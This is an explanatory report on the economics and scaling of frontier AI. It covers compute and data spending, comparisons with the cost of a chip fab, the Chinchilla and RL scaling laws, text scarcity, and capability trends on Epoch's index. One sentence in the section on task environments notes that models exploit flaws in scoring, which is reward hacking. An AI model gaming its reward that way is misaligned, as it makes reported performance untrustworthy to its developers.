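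Company figures support the broad division. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, which makes inference 31% of the total. At Anthropic, inference was about 40% of compute spending in 2025. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) puts serving customers at less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion in compute spending for the first half of 2026. None of these breakdowns shows final training runs separately, since "training" can include runs that never led to a product.

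Inference, unlike research, brings in money immediately. Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt used to serve customers, several times what the capacity normally costs. A developer can spend the surplus on more research, so Patel expects inference's share of compute to fall. Most people in the industry instead expect serving users to take up most compute.

Patel also thinks research and training will become harder to separate if models begin to learn continuously. Final runs could then become much more expensive even if a developer's total budget didn't grow. He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to each have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026. At $10–15 million per megawatt-year, using five gigawatts for a single two-month run would cost $8–13 billion, roughly 25 times the Mythos estimate but less than the price of one fab.

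### Capital expenditure by hyperscalers

Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres, own much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the four largest expected combined capital expenditure of $720–740 billion for the year.

| Company | Capex guidance for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
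| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

In January the total was about $640 billion. The companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the cut is weak evidence of any change in its willingness to spend. Fitzgerald thinks the companies will likely spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

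These totals include more than AI, but they omit companies such as SpaceX and Oracle. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and the rest covers areas such as warehouses and delivery. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years, and the other 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. Patel estimates that worldwide AI capex will be a little over $1 trillion in 2026.

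Sector capex and the developers' compute bills overlap, so adding them would count some hardware twice. When Google buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase is part of Google's capex and the rent is part of Anthropic's costs. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will use about 30% of the compute that comes online in 2026, and 40–50% in 2027.

### Data

AI developers never paid the people who wrote most of the text used in pretraining. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to hire people to write the training sets of 64 language models from scratch. Even at very low wages, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. What developers pay for data is therefore a poor guide to what replacing it would cost.

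Developers pay for data they cannot collect from the web. Specialist firms hire programmers, doctors and other experts to write example answers, compare responses and set difficult problems. Reuters reported in 2025 that two of the largest, Surge AI and Scale AI, had 2024 revenue of more than $1 billion and about $870 million respectively. OpenAI alone spent three times as much on compute that year as the two firms together earned from all their customers.

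RL has also created demand for task environments, which are software in which a model attempts a job and receives a score. Examples include a copy of an office application or a code repository with hidden tests. Building a good environment takes skill, because a model will exploit any flaw in the scoring. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. It also reported that OpenAI expected its data costs, including human experts and environments, to rise from about $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030. The 2025 amount would be about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending.

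Licences for existing material have been cheaper. Google agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon's 2025 agreement with The New York Times was worth $20–25 million a year. Twenty contracts the size of Reddit's would cost $1.2 billion a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute every eleven days in the third quarter of 2026.

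Copyright claims can cost more than licences. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. The settlement covered past conduct and did not license future training, so the payment is a one-off legal cost rather than an annual cost of using books.

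Anthropic's accounts put an upper limit on its data spending. Revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $0.6 billion in the third quarter imply operating costs of $17.5 billion. Compute accounted for $9.9 billion, personnel for $1.7 billion, and a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations for $2.0 billion. The remaining $3.9 billion covers data, sales, legal work and every other expense. Unless Anthropic records some data purchases as long-term assets, data cost at most 39% as much as compute, and probably far less.

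Synthetic data mostly falls outside this ceiling, because developers pay for it by running models on their own or rented chips. The same is true of the many attempts a model makes inside an RL environment. As models generate more of their own training material, more of the cost of data becomes part of the compute bill. Spending on "chips and data" is therefore almost entirely spending on chips.

### Comparison with chipmaking

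The table compares each measure with a $22 billion fab, TSMC's 2026 capital spending budget of $60–64 billion, and the rough estimate of $200–235 billion for all chipmakers' capital spending that year.

| Measure | Amount | Relative to one fab | Relative to TSMC's yearly capex | Relative to chip-industry capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run: Mythos pretraining | At most $0.33–0.5 billion | About 2% | Under 1% | About 0.2% |
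| Cluster: equipment for 200 megawatts | $8–10 billion | 36–45% | 13–17% | 3–5% |
| Data: OpenAI's projection for 2025 | About $1 billion | 5% | Under 2% | About 0.5% |
| Annual compute: Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate | About $40 billion | 1.8 times | 62–67% | 17–20% |
| Annual compute: OpenAI, 2026 plan | $50 billion | 2.3 times | 78–83% | 21–25% |
| Capex of the four largest hyperscalers, 2026 | $720–740 billion | About 33 times | 11–12 times | 3–4 times |

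Only annual compute spending and sector capex have passed the price of a fab. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's spending since January would pass that price around the end of October 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI yet spends as much in a year as TSMC invests, but both could in 2027. If OpenAI's spending doubled, it would exceed even UBS's forecast for TSMC's investment that year.

Buyers of AI hardware outspend chipmakers partly because fabs account for a small part of the hardware's final price. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that logic and memory fabs costing about $6 billion can make enough chips each year for one gigawatt of data centers. Equipping that gigawatt costs $40–50 billion, which also covers chip design, servers, networking and each supplier's profits. This rough estimate implies that the AI industry would have to spend several times the price of a new fab to use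 its entire output.

Over four years, the cost of a fab doubles under Rock's law, or rises by about half at the slower rate since 2002. A cost that grows 2.4-fold a year rises about 33-fold over the same period. If the cost of final training runs grew that fast from the Mythos estimate, a run would cost $11–17 billion in 2030, when a fab would cost $33–44 billion. A run would cost as much as a fab in about 2031 if fab costs rose at the slower rate, and a year or so later under Rock's law.

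## What controlled scaling experiments show

Controlled experiments separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Researchers train a series of models with the same procedure, vary only model size, data or compute, and measure how the results change.

The usual measure in pretraining is the loss. Language models read text as tokens, fragments averaging about 0.8 of an English word, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 7. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

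### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known formula for this loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly the terms shrink as N and D grow. The two terms add up to the reducible loss.

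Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a fixed compute budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. They looked for the best choice in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they found the best model size for each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Third, they fitted a formula for loss in terms of N and D to all the results, giving outliers less weight. All three methods implied that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion.

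DeepMind tested this conclusion with a run that used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The advice was sound, but the published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts and refitted the formula. Their constants fit the data significantly better. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated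 the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

| Constant | Original value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. They also raise E, the estimated irreducible loss, so less of the loss is reducible. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the reducible loss falls from 0.23 to 0.16.

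### What ten times the compute buys

If a developer divides each compute budget C in the best way, N grows in proportion to C^0.51 and D in proportion to C^0.49. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation, which finds the point where shifting compute from data to parameters no longer lowers the loss. Along this path both penalties shrink at the same rate, in proportion to C^−γ, where

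γ = αβ/(α + β) = (0.3478 × 0.3658)/0.7136 ≈ 0.178.

Since 10^−0.178 is about 0.66, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. The table applies this rule to Chinchilla.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 230 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
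| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 740 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.9 trillion | 125 trillion | 0.030 | 1.848 |

The loss keeps falling, but each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the one before. The first lowers it by 0.053 and the fourth by only 0.015. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

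Spending affects loss only through the compute it buys. If a developer spends S dollars and each dollar buys p FLOP, then C = pS and the reducible loss is proportional to (pS)^−0.178. Raising spending from $100 million to $1 billion removes about a third of the reducible loss, and so does raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion. Doubling either the budget or the FLOP per dollar reduces it by about 12%. The curve therefore has no special point at $10 billion or at the price of a fab. If progress stalled there, the cause would have to be something the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of text or funding.

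### Lower loss and greater ability

Users care about what a model can do, and ability doesn't follow the loss in any fixed way. If a task has 20 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. The completion rate can therefore jump suddenly even if the error rate per step falls steadily.

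The choice of metric can produce an apparent plateau. Marin, an open project that develops language models, trained a series called Delphi with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP score near chance on standard tests, even though the probabilities underlying their answers improve smoothly. Judged by test scores alone, the extra compute might have seemed to achieve nothing. Marin therefore predicts the probabilities from compute, then converts them into scores with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models.

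The loss can also keep falling while the abilities people want barely improve. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on practical experience of training models, says that a model learns whatever its dataset contains. Ordinary web text has far more celebrity gossip and forum chat than advanced mathematics, so a large model can lower its loss a great deal before it learns much mathematics. Smaller models can learn the mathematics if developers choose data that contains more of it. The essay attributes much of recent AI progress to such improvements in data. It also argues that clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed kind of data, and that people often apply them more widely than the evidence allows.

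E measures how unpredictable a particular body of text is and differs between datasets, so it is not a ceiling on ability. A comment under *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that more text keeps helping because the world contains a vast number of kinds of thing that are each rare. Once a model has mastered those that appear every hundred billion tokens, it can start on those that appear every trillion. The formula cannot show whether that rarer knowledge is worth its cost.

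### How much text there is

Scaling models along the Chinchilla path requires ever more text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate how much text people have written, and a later revision updates their figures to 2024. They start from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they arrive at a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

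Villalobos and colleagues estimate that only 10–40% of this web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, but that repeating it in training can multiply its effective amount by three to five. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known datasets had roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with an uncertainty range of 2026 to 2032.

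A run on 400 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the cost per FLOP in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster, the run would come to about $22 billion, the price of one leading-edge fab. This match is the closest the scaling literature comes to a technical reason for a stall at that price, but it is a coincidence. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the same run will cost half as much two years later. Developers also often "overtrain", using a smaller model and more text than the formula's optimum, because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, text would run out at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost only $2.6 billion.

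Under the corrected formula, the reducible loss would be about 0.021 at 400 trillion tokens and the best model size. Making the model larger without adding text could not lower it below 0.0095, because that much comes from the limited data. The loss would then reach a true plateau, provided the formula still held at 85,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

### Repeating text

The allowance for repetition in these estimates is based on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, in some cases repeating the same text as many as 1,500 times. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs, or passes through the data, on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

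They modelled this by replacing D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R*, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Training for four epochs on the same text is worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 epochs are worth about 10.5 times as much. Further repetition can never raise the value above about 16 times the original amount.

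Later work suggests that even this formula overstates the benefit of repeating data. In the experiments in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the loss eventually rose when models repeated data too often, whereas the formula predicts that it levels off. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. The penalty grows faster than the number of repetitions and is larger for large models with little unique text, which are what a developer would be training if it had money left to spend but no new data.

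A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that Muennighoff and colleagues worked with less than a trillion tokens, while recent datasets exceed 30 trillion. A dataset that large already contains many differently worded explanations of most ideas, so repeating it might help less.

Better methods can get more out of the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how to train models when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. Its best recipe repeats the data, uses stronger safeguards against overfitting and combines the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, the recipe's performance limit matched what a standard recipe would achieve with 5.17 times as much data. A single model, eight times smaller than the group, kept most of the benefit of combining models by learning from the group. Fitted curves predict that the advantage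 persists with more data, but 200 million tokens is a tiny fraction of a frontier dataset.

### Synthetic data

Models can also write their own training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so models can produce enough text. But models trained repeatedly on their own output risk losing the variety of human writing.

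*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares mixtures of web text and synthetic text by training 1-billion-parameter models on up to 200 billion tokens. Synthetic text alone was not significantly better than web text alone. Mixing web text with any type of synthetic text worked much better than using that type alone. For textbook-style synthetic text, a mixture that was one-third synthetic did better than one that was two-thirds synthetic. These results suggest that synthetic text can extend the supply of human text but not replace it.

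Synthetic training data is more promising for mathematics and programming than for essay writing, because software can check answers and discard the wrong ones, while no equally reliable check exists for the quality of an essay. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for instance, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples.

Other kinds of existing text also help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of data, even for models tested only on ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, and conclude that these stocks are too small to prevent a shortage.

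### Sparse models

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that text will run out sooner because many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Sparsity saves compute, but Nesov cites measurements showing that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times higher for a model that uses one-eighth of its parameters than for one that uses them all, and six times higher for one that uses one-thirty-second.

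Nesov starts from 40 tokens per parameter, the best ratio Meta found for its dense model Llama 3. Six times that is 240. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need

D = √(240 × 4 × 10²⁷ / 6) = 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 400 trillion. Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba have disclosed datasets of 36–40 trillion tokens, which five epochs would stretch to at most 200 trillion. At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the requirement rises to 1,400 trillion tokens.

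A model can fall somewhat short of the best ratio of text to parameters without losing much efficiency, however. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with half the ideal amount of text and twice the parameters has only 3% more reducible loss, equivalent to losing about 14% of its compute. With a quarter of the ideal text, the reducible loss is 12% higher, equivalent to losing 46% of the compute. These figures are for dense models, and a shortage of text may affect sparse models more. They suggest that a moderate shortage would make pretraining less efficient well before it stopped progress.

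### Reinforcement learning

RL needs much less human text because the model learns from its own attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public experiment on how RL scales, described in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that software could check. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems it had not trained on.

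The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the starting score, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s is the steepness. With ScaleRL, the best recipe tested, s was about 2. At that steepness, a model reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Beyond that, even a thousandfold increase in compute would add less than 1% of the gain. In the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so there is no comparable point.

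Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The later results closely followed the prediction. The same approach worked for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and for joint training on mathematics and code.

The ceiling depends on the model, recipe and set of problems, though. Before settling on ScaleRL, the team raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise numbers in the last step of the model's calculations. Repeated runs of the final recipe differed by only about 0.02. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first. Scout reached a much higher ceiling than the small model and passed the small model's results with one-sixth of the RL compute. Other changes, such as different ways of averaging the training signal, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

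*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that it can be hard to tell whether a ceiling exists. The study compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute, the pattern Meta reported for its Muse Spark model. The team trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. Both formulas fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off. The straight line must eventually bend because no score can exceed 100%, but early results may give little warning of where. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

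Nesov raises a related concern that RL may only make a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce, in which case its potential would depend on pretraining. In one experiment Nesov cites, RL-trained models solved more problems than the original models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when both had up to several hundred. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on most mathematics tests, using 1,024 attempts. On a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, however, mathematics training raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Across six tests, about 13% of the trained model's responses used an approach that was absent from 16 samples of the original model's answers to the same question. A larger sample might have contained those approaches, so they may not have been new.

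### Computation at answering time

RL also teaches models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Longer chains take more compute each time someone uses the model, so developers can improve answers by using more compute either during training or afterwards.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) with those from compute used at answering time, using charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times more answering-time compute raised a model's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from only about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more compute. A later OpenAI chart showed a similar result, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.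 Ord concluded that RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, so ten times more RL compute improves scores about as much as three times more answering-time compute.

Scaling up RL was still good value at first because developers had spent so little on it. If RL compute rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total cost of training grows by only 9%. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, as appeared to happen with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute, which no developer could afford.

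That last estimate combines several rough conversion rates, so it could be wrong by a large factor. The twofold ratio is better supported, but it describes one company's models on a narrow set of tests. Khatri and colleagues' results, published the same month, suggest the ratio is not fixed, because both the recipe and model size changed how much a given amount of RL achieved.

The ratio also leaves out how often people use a model. A developer pays for RL once but for longer reasoning at every use. Suppose it spends $500 million on RL for a model and $10 billion a year on answering users. Ten times more RL would cost an extra $4.5 billion. By Ord's rule, the model could then match its old results with a third of the reasoning, saving about $6.7 billion a year. The next tenfold increase would cost another $45 billion and save only $2.2 billion a year. Heavy use therefore justifies more RL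 than training costs alone would suggest, but in this example it would not justify the second increase.

One reader, drawing on an argument from OpenAI, objected to Ord that even if costs grow exponentially, better models may also become exponentially more valuable, and the revenue can pay for the next increase. This objection concerns how far along the scaling curves developers can afford to go, not the curves themselves. In reply to readers' questions, Ord said he expected some further cheap gains from RL and an appreciable slowdown starting in 2027 rather than 2026. He also warned that RL mainly improves skills that developers can check automatically, so test scores may overstate progress in other skills.

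### Beyond the tested range

Scaling laws can accurately predict a model's loss from much smaller training runs. Before training its largest Delphi model, Marin published a forecast of the final loss based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. But that model used about 1/200 of GPT-4's compute and roughly 1/500,000 of what a run costing as much as a fab would use. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further the target is from the runs used to fit it.

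Small errors matter more at large scale because there is less loss left to remove. The standard error of E in the corrected fit is 0.03, larger than the 0.021 of reducible loss that the formula gives for a run at the price of a fab. The fit therefore cannot reliably show how much improvement would remain possible. The RL experiments are also far smaller than a run at that price. At the hardware costs in the 100,000-chip example, the 400,000 chip-hours behind ScaleRL cost roughly $0.6 million.

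A curve can also flatten because of a mistake. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* lists components that must work together for scaling to succeed, including the training objective, the data, the network design, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the computing infrastructure. Khatri and colleagues found, for example, that RL runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while still improving on problems like those in training. Larger batches avoided this. An experimenter who tried only small batches might have mistaken the flattening for a limit of RL.

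Each experiment also holds the method fixed, so it cannot measure the effect of a better one. Under an influential 2020 scaling law, developers with ten times more compute should make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher without more compute because its developers abandoned that rule. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate, with a wide range of uncertainty, that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance about 2.5-fold each year. If a new method arrives before gains from the old one run out, capabilities can keep rising even though each method's curve flattens. Experiments on existing methods cannot show when the next one will arrive or how much it will cost to use.

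## What happened to capabilities as spending rose

Released models provide evidence about scaling at far higher levels of compute than any controlled experiment, but developers change data, methods and budgets at the same time. In late 2024 and 2025, many observers thought the latest releases marked the start of a plateau.

### Disappointment with larger models

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of their developers' hopes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall".

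Both could have been right, because Sutskever was talking only about pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1-preview, which it had trained with RL to reason at length before answering. In December it announced o3, which scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. In April OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service.

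GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and expectations for it were very high. On launch day, a fault in the software that chose between fast answers and slow reasoning made the model look worse than it was. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of scaling, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility that AI might not get much better than it already was.

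The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a less dramatic picture. The scores below come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | 129.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
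| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 scored more than 8 points above GPT-4o, so making the model larger still helped. GPT-4.5 disappointed because o1 already scored 5 points higher, and GPT-4.1 soon matched GPT-4.5 at a small fraction of the price. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 points above o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of scale. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, because the company was getting more from post-training a smaller model. Critics were right that a bigger pretraining run alone no longer produced the best model, but GPT-5's performance is not evidence of what happens when a developer scales up everything at once.

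The effect of RL is easier to isolate in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained network as V3, which it had released a month earlier. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. R1 also outscored GPT-4.5 on a far smaller budget.

Progress continued after GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 in November 2025, and Oriol Vinyals, one of its technical leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. Sutskever still argued that month that the age of scaling had given way to an age of research. He thought more compute would help but would not transform what models can do.

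### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach, which builds on a method for comparing students who took different exams.

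Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. The same models would score 39% and 59% on WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08.

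Results from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark place the two on a common scale. A chain of such overlaps can link benchmarks that differ too much in difficulty for any single model to get informative scores on all of them. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 165 isn't "10% better" than 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force scores to rise over time.

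Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a gain of 13 points takes a model from 20% to 80%. GPT-4.5 was 2 points above the non-reasoning trend when OpenAI released it. GPT-5, which many people took as a sign of stagnation, was almost exactly on the reasoning trend.

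Epoch AI tested for the acceleration using four ways of preparing the data, including one that corrects for more frequent releases, which can look like faster progress. Its main conclusions held in all four.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record later that month. Epoch AI's trend had projected 168 for Fable 5.2's release date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. The record was about five months ahead of the trend but still within the interval, at its upper limit. The comparison is slightly inexact because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in early November, after fitting the trend.

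The length of tasks that AI models can complete also rose quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later update, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

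### Scores and spending

OpenAI's compute spending rose about 2.8-fold in 2025, and the company planned a further 3.1-fold rise in 2026. The highest ECI score of any released model rose from 142.7 at the end of 2024 to 155.1 at the end of 2025 and 174 in November 2026. If spending were the only cause, each tenfold increase would have added about 28 points in 2025 and 38 in 2026. Diminishing returns would have made the 2026 figure lower than the 2025 figure.

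Capabilities therefore did not plateau on this measure when annual compute spending passed the price of a leading-edge fab. However, Anthropic's spending for 2026 reached that price only around the end of October, days before the company released Fable 5.2, so it must have developed the model mostly with earlier and smaller spending. No known final training run has cost anywhere near as much as a fab. The record supports the floor reading of the claim, but there has been little time to observe capabilities above the threshold.

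The record also does not show that spending caused the gains. Suppose capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and physical compute accounts for 56% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, the share is only 38%. Either combination can produce a straight line of 14 points a year, so the split cannot be inferred from the line. Developers also improved their data in the same years, which this calculation counts as an improvement in methods.

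ECI scores began rising more than twice as fast in 2024, but OpenAI's data centre capacity grew steadily, tripling in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. A new method, RL for reasoning, explains the acceleration better than a sudden rise in spending does. But RL also gave developers a new way to use compute, and they could not have kept scaling it up without large budgets.

### Dividing the credit between compute and methods

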